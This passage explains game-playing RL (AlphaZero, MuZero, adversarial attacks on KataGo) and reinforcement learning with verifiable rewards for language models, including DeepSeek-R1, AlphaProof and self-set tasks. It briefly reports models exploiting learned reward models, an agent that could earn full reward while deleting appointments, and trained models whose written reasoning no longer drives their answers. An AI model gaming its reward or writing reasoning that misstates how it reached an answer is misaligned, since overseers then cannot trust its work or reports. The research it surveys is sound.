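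Search remained important after training. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network always played its most probable move and was rated 3,055.

### AlphaZero, and the hardware behind the hours

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use the symmetry of the Go board to turn each training position into eight, and it updated a single network continually instead of testing each new network against the best one so far. The figures below come from Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

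| Game | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier program | Match after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | Won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo, both champion programs, relied on rules and features written by people. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 60,000, which suggests that AlphaZero's network was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

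In these matches AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, and 44 ordinary processor cores. Training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 of a newer type to update the network. Generating the chess games took nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours, which would have taken the four chips used in play about 15 months. The Go run would have taken them more than 44 years. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi, with 800 simulations per move.

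The hardware figures for AlphaGo Zero are also easy to misread, because they count only the chips used in play. It played on four TPUs, whereas AlphaGo Lee needed 48 and the version before that needed 176 graphics processors. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, presented this as growing efficiency, with a chart of power consumption. In training, however, 64 graphics processors updated the network, and many more machines must have been generating games. Each move took about 0.4 seconds of search. If an average game had 200 moves, the 4.9 million games contained over 12 years of search, and about 1,500 games had to run at once to fit that into three days.

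### What MuZero removed

AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to decide who had won. Its search also used them in three ways: to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognise when an imagined game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed all three uses from the search.

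MuZero learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third takes a hidden state and predicts move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. During training, the program starts from a point in a game it has played, feeds in the actions that followed, and compares its predictions with the real rewards, the search's choices and the later results. The hidden state only has to contain the information needed for these predictions, so it need not be a picture of the board.

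MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with less computation for each position in the search. It set a record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games, where its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. In Go, the learned model worked as well as the exact rules even when the search ran for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In the Atari games, searching beyond about 100 simulations didn't improve play, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for those games.

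MuZero looked ahead without using the rules of the game, but it still had to play millions of real games that followed them. A separate program ran those games, listed the legal moves in the current position and announced the result.

### What games offer

In his 1995 article *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro explained why board games suit this kind of learning. They are hard to play well, but their inputs and measures of performance are clear-cut, and a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the result. A program can therefore use the rules of the game as an exact verifier of its results.

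Simulated play is also fast, and these systems use an enormous amount of it. A person who played one game of Go a day would need over 13,000 years to play the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run. OpenAI Five, a system for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, played about 180 years of games against itself every day, according to the company's 2018 announcement. MuZero's Atari record took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and its median score was still seven times that of the human testers. Learning a game in hours or days therefore reflects the speed of the computers much more than the amount of experience the system needed. A robot or a medical trial can't produce experience as quickly as simulated play can.

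Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. An untrained network would lose every game against a champion, and its rewards would be as uninformative as those from eight failed attempts at a mathematics problem. Two copies of the same network stay evenly matched as it improves, and every game of Go has a winner and a loser. Developers of language models, by contrast, have to keep searching for problems of suitable difficulty.

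Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a new network from random weights by having it play only against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. A random network almost always loses to KataGo, a problem that self-play avoids, so they started with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the new network began to win. The network also learned to predict other things, such as who would control each point on the board, which helped because it could learn these from lost games.

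### One network, one game

AlphaZero is a general algorithm, but the researchers trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go, starting from random weights. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. In the blog post *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues wrote that AI systems could master specific skills but often failed at "even slightly modified tasks". By contrast, a language model uses one network for every task, applying what it learned from text.

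### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, still had weaknesses after learning through self-play. Their attacking program, the adversary, also used tree search, but whenever it was KataGo's turn in a simulated game, the search took the move from KataGo's own network. This let the adversary plan around the mistakes KataGo would make. It had to run KataGo's network many times but didn't need access to the network's weights.

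The first adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training budget and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when the original KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour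 per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary is so bad at Go that it loses to amateurs, who see what it is doing and protect their stones. But its trick is simple enough for a person to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. People have also used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

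This is surprising because self-play seems to be constant practice against an opponent searching for weaknesses. Idealised forms of self-play do end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice a network learns mainly about the positions that its own games and searches reach. Playing an equal opponent makes learning efficient, but that opponent has the same weaknesses. If neither copy has learned to attack a ring of stones, few such attacks occur, and nothing corrects the mistaken evaluation.

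### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such an attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, it used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

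In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more than a year of such training, along with two others, and new adversaries beat all three. In one of the others, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a strong Go program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, because the usual type of network examines the board in small patches and may therefore misjudge large groups.

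| Defence | Simulations per move for the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from prepared attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table used rings of stones, with variations that look minor to human players. Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo by inducing it to give away two stones for nothing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move.

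The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. Training against a known attack took little compute and worked well, but it didn't protect against the next variation.

Because the new type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause, though they can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one player, or collecting a much larger set of attacks to train on. The second option is limited by the computing power needed to find attacks. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

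## How do language models learn from checked answers?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several complete attempts at a problem. A verifier checks the result of each, and a policy gradient method, usually GRPO, makes the successful attempts more likely. Training then moves on to other problems and eventually returns to the first. Lambert notes that a run can revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, while fine-tuning on examples usually passes over its data only once or twice. The model writes new attempts each time it revisits a problem, so it gets new rewards, whereas a repeated example only shows it the same text again.

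Researchers tried early forms of this from 2022. Lambert counts OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) as the first models to use it successfully. DeepSeek published the weights and much of the training method, and other developers soon followed. Lambert's list of notable technical reports on reasoning models has 26 entries for 2025. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues describe RLVR as a standard part of training language models.

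### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero was an experiment in training on outcomes alone, and R1 was the version meant for users. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

For R1-Zero, the team skipped supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that training on human solutions would restrict what the model tried, partly because people tend to leave their checking and second thoughts out of written solutions. The team prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with each part between its own markers, but didn't tell it how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to correct use of the markers. A program checked accuracy by comparing a mathematical answer with the stored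 one or by running the model's code on a set of tests. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and GRPO used the 512 rewards to compute one update. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

The team tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% at the start to 77.9% at the end. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, far above the average human contestant's. On the MATH benchmark, most of the improvement came from the harder problems. Accuracy on the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while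 the easier levels reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there.

The attempts also became much longer, growing from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Length itself earned no reward, so the attempts probably grew because longer ones were more often correct. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth to the model alone, but their settings had some influence. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. In the longer attempts the model checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common, and an intermediate version wrote "an aha moment" partway through some algebra before starting again.

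Nobody wrote demonstrations of this behaviour for R1-Zero, but the base model had probably seen plenty. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of written-out reasoning. It also contained web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. On this account, the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. A later section discusses whether this is a new ability.

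The reported cost was low. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, which comes to $202,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, or about four cents per attempt. The further training for R1 brought the total to $294,000. This is the cost of the reinforcement learning for a company that already has a strong base model. It excludes pretraining that model, trial runs on smaller models, and wages.

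### Why R1 went back to examples

R1-Zero was hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one solution, probably because the base model had learned mainly from text in those two languages and the reward was the same for either. It was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples.
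2. The model went through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. The team sampled many solutions, kept the good ones, and added examples of writing and other tasks. They then fine-tuned the base model again on this larger collection.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

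| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

After stage 1, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but did much worse on the AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The finished R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The language reward also made a smaller test model slightly worse at programming.

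Stage 3 combined the two kinds of training. Its reasoning examples were technically labels, but a model trained on outcomes had written them. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several much smaller models on about 800,000 such examples, and they became strong reasoners without any reinforcement learning of their own.

Stage 4 used a measure of helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, which DeepSeek-V3 rather than a person had compared. The team used the learned rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With more of these steps, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

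Some of R1's apparent personality comes from the annotators. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, and the rewritten examples taught R1 to write "I". The DeepSeek team chose this style because users found it engaging, but warns that it may lead people to trust the model too much.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

DeepSeek checked only final results. The training set included 26,000 mathematics questions but no proofs, because the team could not mark proofs reliably. It also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn full marks between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

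Lean removes both problems, since it checks every step of a formal proof and a lucky guess can't pass. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system Google DeepMind built around Lean. It treats a proof as a game for one player. The position is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic, a short command that makes Lean carry out one step of the proof. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so a 12-step proof scores −12 and shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into separate parts, only the part with the longest proof counts, which favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

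AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion weights to suggest tactics and predict how many steps remain. A tree search like AlphaZero's then explores the suggestions. Because a proof has no opponent, AlphaProof can keep growing one tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time, whereas a Go program has to commit to a move before its opponent replies.

Before it learned from checked answers, the network was trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's public library.

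#### Eighty million statements

AlphaProof needed theorems to practise on, but people had written far too few in Lean. The team fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, starting from about 2,500 translations by experts. The model turned roughly a million problems into 80 million formal statements, many of them different versions of the same problem.

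Many of the translations were wrong. The translator's output was correct 60% of the time on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that can be proved or disproved. AlphaProof chose at random which of the two to try. If it had tried only proofs, every attempt at a false statement would have failed.

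AlphaProof learned by expert iteration. Its network trained to predict the tactics in the proofs and disproofs that its search found. A scheduling program prioritised new statements and those with mixed results, and gave more search time to statements that earlier attempts had failed to prove or disprove. One tenth of each training batch came from human-written proofs in Mathlib. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one Google chip running for a day), and producing the translations took another 100,000.

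#### Training on one problem

If a problem was too hard for search alone, AlphaProof trained on it specifically. A Gemini model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of the network then trained on the variants and the original in the same learning loop. This let it learn from solving easier variants before it could solve the original.

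AlphaProof solved more problems with more computation, but each improvement required at least ten times as much. On 258 past Olympiad problems, none of them in geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one TPU and 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours. Training on variants raised this to 53.9% at 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% at 500. At 500 TPU-days, it solved about three quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

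The team froze the system before the 2024 Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants had solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions under the official rules. Together, the programs scored 28 points out of 42, which earned a silver-medal score and fell one point short of gold. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result that July. AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants for each problem it solved, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems.

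People and other models did part of the work. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, although the automatic translator also correctly translated the three that AlphaProof solved. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property". Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these, and AlphaProof quickly disproved about 99% of the wrong ones on two of the problems but only 7% on the hardest. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the original question.

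### From answers to actions

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands, editing files or clicking buttons. The same kind of training applies to agents, but each attempt is a series of actions, and the verifier checks the resulting state.

DeepSeek's training data included about 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task had a description of the bug, the faulty code and a set of tests, at least some of which the code failed. A repair counted as correct if it passed all the tests. But large test suites take a long time to run, and the chips sit idle until the results arrive. Guo and colleagues therefore did little reinforcement learning on software, and they reported no large improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks. They suggested running the tests in the background while training continued.

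Suppose an agent that uses a computer is asked to move Tuesday's meeting to Thursday. After the attempt, a program can look in the calendar's database for a meeting on Thursday with the same title and guests. It should also check that the old entry is gone and that nothing else has changed. Otherwise, an agent could get full reward even if it deleted other appointments. If the training method compares 16 attempts, it needs 16 identical copies of the calendar. The starting state, the permitted actions and the check together make up a training environment.

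People who weren't thinking about AI training did much of the work behind these environments. Programmers on GitHub wrote tests to protect their own projects. DeepSeek also collected 5,151 contest problems from the site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Neither site publishes its full tests, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test inputs. The team then checked the tests against thousands of contestants' past entries, dropping any test that a correct entry failed and favouring tests that caught incorrect ones.

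Developers and researchers also build environments from scratch. ReasoningGym, an open collection of more than 100 kinds of puzzle, has a hand-written scoring rule for each kind. Lambert's list shows developers relying more on generated tasks for agents during 2025, including for Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July and DeepSeek V3.2 in December. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls RLVR "fundamentally constrained" to checkable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Environments make more tasks checkable, but for each new application someone has to decide how the data will show that a task is finished.

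### Does rewarding answers improve the reasoning?

An answer-only reward also reinforces faulty steps that happen to end in a right answer, as in Uesato and colleagues' experiment. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether RLVR improves the written reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, find evidence that RLVR widens the range of mathematics and programming problems a model can solve. They re-examined experiments that use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches the right answer. With many attempts, a model can do well on this measure by luck, so they introduced a stricter one, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They also found that RLVR favours correct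 reasoning from early in training. CoT-Pass@K requires a person or a program to judge every line of reasoning, which is much less certain than matching a number.

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical account of how this can happen when the reward looks only at answers. A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share s of the attempts is sound. The average reward is sα + (1 − s)β. Measured against that average, the two kinds of attempt have these expected advantages:

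sound: (1 − s)(α − β)

faulty: −s(α − β)

If sound reasoning reaches the correct answer with probability α = 0.9, faulty reasoning does so with probability β = 0.3, and half of the attempts are sound, the average advantage is 0.3 for sound reasoning and −0.3 for faulty reasoning. If α equals β, the quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the chance of a correct answer, and both average advantages are zero.

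Yu and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. They took small models that could already follow instructions, mainly Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, and trained them with RLVR on 40 ReasoningGym tasks, most of them outside mathematics. Their first measure, causal importance, cuts the reasoning off after k tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. With T tokens of reasoning in all, the score is

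(1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where the sum runs over every cut-off point and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. A score near zero means that the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

The second measure, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning is complete enough for a reader. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out twice, once with the original question and once from the reasoning alone. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two results agree. The test is lenient because it doesn't require every step to be present or the answer to be right.

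Accuracy generally rose during training, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In one task, the model had to apply a list of operations, such as mirroring and cropping, to a grid of numbers. It got better at giving the final grid while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

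The researchers then trained the same model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended low, this worked just as well, and the model that wrote out its reasoning was on average about 5 points less accurate. Where at least one measure had ended high, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things on different tasks. Wen and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning steps are correct, in subjects where it can rarely reach the answer without them. Yu and colleagues tested whether the steps affect the answer, and found that many of their puzzles didn't require any. Both results fit the calculation above, in which an answer-only reward improves reasoning to the extent that the answer depends on it. Wen and colleagues' findings are therefore better evidence about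 hard mathematics than about easy tasks, where a model may write out reasoning that plays no part in its answer. Yu and colleagues' models were small, with at most 7 billion weights, so the exact proportions they found may not hold for much larger ones.

Training on a few demonstrations before RLVR changed the results considerably. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks with scores near zero and first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without examples, and sufficiency at about 0.65, compared with below 0.1. With 512 examples, sufficiency reached about 0.75. Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples but reached 50 to 63% with the larger sets.

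Adding either measure to the reward also worked, and it needed no examples. Rewarding one measure tended to raise the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also measured sufficiency with any restatement of the question removed, and the improvement remained. But the extra rewards carried no information about how to solve a task, and they did not reliably improve accuracy where the model started with almost no correct answers.

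## Can a system set its own tasks and judge its own answers?

People wrote the questions that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on, and a program compared its answers with a stored key. AlphaProof's 80 million theorems began as ordinary mathematics problems. Since 2025, researchers have tried to remove these human inputs one at a time. In some methods, a model writes the tasks and a program still checks the answers. In others, the model also judges its own answers, and one small experiment dropped pretraining as well. Papers often call these methods "zero data". That is usually accurate for the training examples, but every method still uses some outside information, and the amount varies a lot.

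### Writing the tasks

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a method in which one pretrained language model plays two roles. As the proposer it writes small programming tasks, and as the solver it attempts them. An executor, a program that runs code, checks both roles. Most tasks consist of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input, with one of the three hidden from the solver:

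- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The executor runs the program on that input and records the output, so the model can't get the answer key wrong. The executor also rejects programs that have syntax errors, do something unsafe, or give different outputs on different runs.

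The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is right. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's pass rate s on the new task:

r = 0 if s = 0, and 1 − s otherwise.

A task that the solver always gets right earns the proposer nothing, and neither does an impossible one. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, so training pushes the proposer towards tasks that are just short of impossible. But a lone success is unreliable evidence for the solver, and several later methods pay most for tasks of medium difficulty. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, use

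r = 1 − 2|s − ½|,

which is 1 for a task the solver gets right half the time and only 0.25 for one it gets right once in eight attempts. Yu, Chen and Tan (2026), in *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit*, use the smaller of s and 1 − s, which gives the same shape at half the height. They also prove that the solver's expected training signal is proportional to the chance of a mixed result, which is highest at s = ½. In their system, though, the task-setter only chooses how hard a task should be. People supplied the programs that generate the tasks and the verifiers that mark them.

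Yoshiyama and colleagues use self-set tasks to prepare for a single hard programming problem. The proposer is given the target problem and writes related ones. For example, one target is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes it. One of the proposer's related problems is to find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list. The proposer writes a solution program first and then a matching problem statement, so the statement is less likely to conflict with the tests. The solver trains on these problems and then attempts the target. This training raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, by 35 percentage points on a set of hard problems, even though the method had no way to check answers to the targets themselves. The set included only problems that the model had solved at least once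 in 512 attempts, and the method failed where the model almost never found the answer. The method's outside inputs were a Python interpreter, the target problem and a pretrained model.

The checker can be specialised software instead of a general code executor. OPT-Zero, the system in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), learns to turn written problems into a form that optimisation software can solve, and its rewards come from that software. OPT-Zero averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks with no expert-written examples, more than most methods that use them. The average was 69.1% when the researchers left the answering role untrained.

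A model can sometimes produce a reliable answer key without an executor if it writes the answer before the question's context. *LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used this method to train models to reason over long documents. Because a model that reads long documents badly will also write bad questions about them, the model first wrote a short list of invented facts, with questions and answers, and then spread the facts over eight long documents. It kept only the questions that it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, which were 17.7% of questions for one model and 13.1% for another. Many of the questions it always failed were faulty, for instance because two documents contradicted each other. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 57.4 for the first model and from 44.6 to 45.7 for the second.

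### When the tasks become too similar

SPADE, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, tested on models of up to 30 billion weights, goes further and has the model write whole training environments. In its designer role, the model writes a game or a collection of simulated tools as a Python program, along with a hint. In its agent role, the same model plays the environment with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is based on the difference:

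r = (average reward with the hint) − (average reward without it).

The hint doesn't help if the agent has already mastered the environment or if the environment is impossible. It raises the agent's reward by a large amount only when the agent can almost manage the task. In one generated environment, the hint raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.65. This increase has a weight of 0.4 in the designer's reward. The other 0.6 is for a bonus given to environments in which the agent succeeds about 40 to 60% of the time.

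The largest model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3. The same model reached 53.0 when trained for equally long on a collection of human-built environments. Most of the improvement was on puzzles that resemble the generated games. Scores on the AIME mathematics contest rose by only about one point.

SPADE still uses human data. For each new environment the designer reads passages from a collection of 15,000 documents, which for the games were about mathematics and science. It also has a memory of earlier environments and can vary the ones with the largest benefit from the hint. Liu and colleagues removed these parts to see what each contributed:

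| Version of SPADE (30 billion weights) | Average of eight benchmarks, best checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 50.2 |
| Full method | 58.3 |
| Without the human documents | 53.5 |
| Without the memory | 53.2 |
| Without the memory or designer training | 40.5 |
| Environments written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

Without the documents, the environments became nearly identical. The estimated number of distinct environments in every hundred fell from 68 to 4. Late in training, the designer produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The score of 53.5 overstates how well this run went, because it comes from the best checkpoint, at about step 111 of 400, and performance declined afterwards.

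This kind of collapse follows from how a policy gradient works. When a maze earns a high reward, training makes mazes more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and fewer tasks that might have earned more. The documents give the designer a source of variety, much as an opponent's moves lead to new positions when a Go program plays itself. A designer that reads only its own earlier work has no such source. But variety isn't sufficient, because the version with no memory and no designer training kept all its variety and still ended almost ten points below the untrained model.

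### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Unlike these systems, R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no independent way to determine the right answer. It trains two copies of the same pretrained model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. It treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct, as *CPMobius* does. R-Zero keeps only questions for which the share of the solver's answers that match this one is neither too high nor too low.

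In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on two Qwen3 base models. The smaller model's average score on mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following rose from 44.9 to 49.6, and the larger model's rose from 50.7 to 55.0. With R-Zero, scores peaked after two rounds of training and then fell.

Voting can also replace the answer key when people write the questions. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on test questions without using their answers. Each attempt earns 1 if it agrees with the majority of the model's attempts and 0 if it doesn't. The trained model can do better than the majority votes used to train it, and comes close to a model trained on the true answers.

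A later comparison found much the same. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Its average was 64.5% before training, 71.7% after training on the true answers and 71.1% after training on majority votes, so training without the answer key lowered the result by only 0.6 points. But people had written these problems and made sure that each had one short answer, which voting requires.

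#### Why votes help and then fail

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer exceeds 10%. A vote over many attempts will nearly always pick the right answer, because the mistakes are scattered across different answers. Training the model on the winning answer can then raise its accuracy on that problem from 40% towards 100% without outside help.

On another problem, a tempting mistake may be more common than the right answer. Suppose five of eight attempts make this mistake, two are right and one gives some other answer. The majority answer earns a reward of 1, so the five mistaken attempts each get a GRPO advantage of about +0.77, while the two correct attempts and the other wrong one each get −1.29. Training then makes the mistake more common, which increases its majority in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*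 (2026) illustrates this cycle with a popular wrong answer whose share of the vote grows from round to round. Once all eight attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so training has no signal to correct the mistake.

A model that starts out strong can therefore improve quickly, because the right answer wins the vote on many of its problems. Improvement slows as those problems run out. When a wrong answer wins the vote, training reinforces it and may also make the model worse at similar problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the correct answer is especially likely to lose the vote on complex reasoning tasks.

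Letting a system set its own questions probably makes this worse. If the challenger is rewarded most for questions that evenly divide the solver's answers, it learns to write questions on which the vote is least reliable. A code executor gives the right answer even when the solver's answers are divided. Unreliable votes may be one reason R-Zero peaked so early, although Chu and colleagues did not test this.

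Several methods try to make the vote safer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting amplifies noise when agreement is weak. It rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks candidate answers with an outside tool, which partly restores the verifier that the vote replaced. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the field still lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

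A self-trained model can keep improving after two rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained an image-reading model on tasks and pictures that the model made itself. Its average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. Five rounds are too few to show where the improvement ends.

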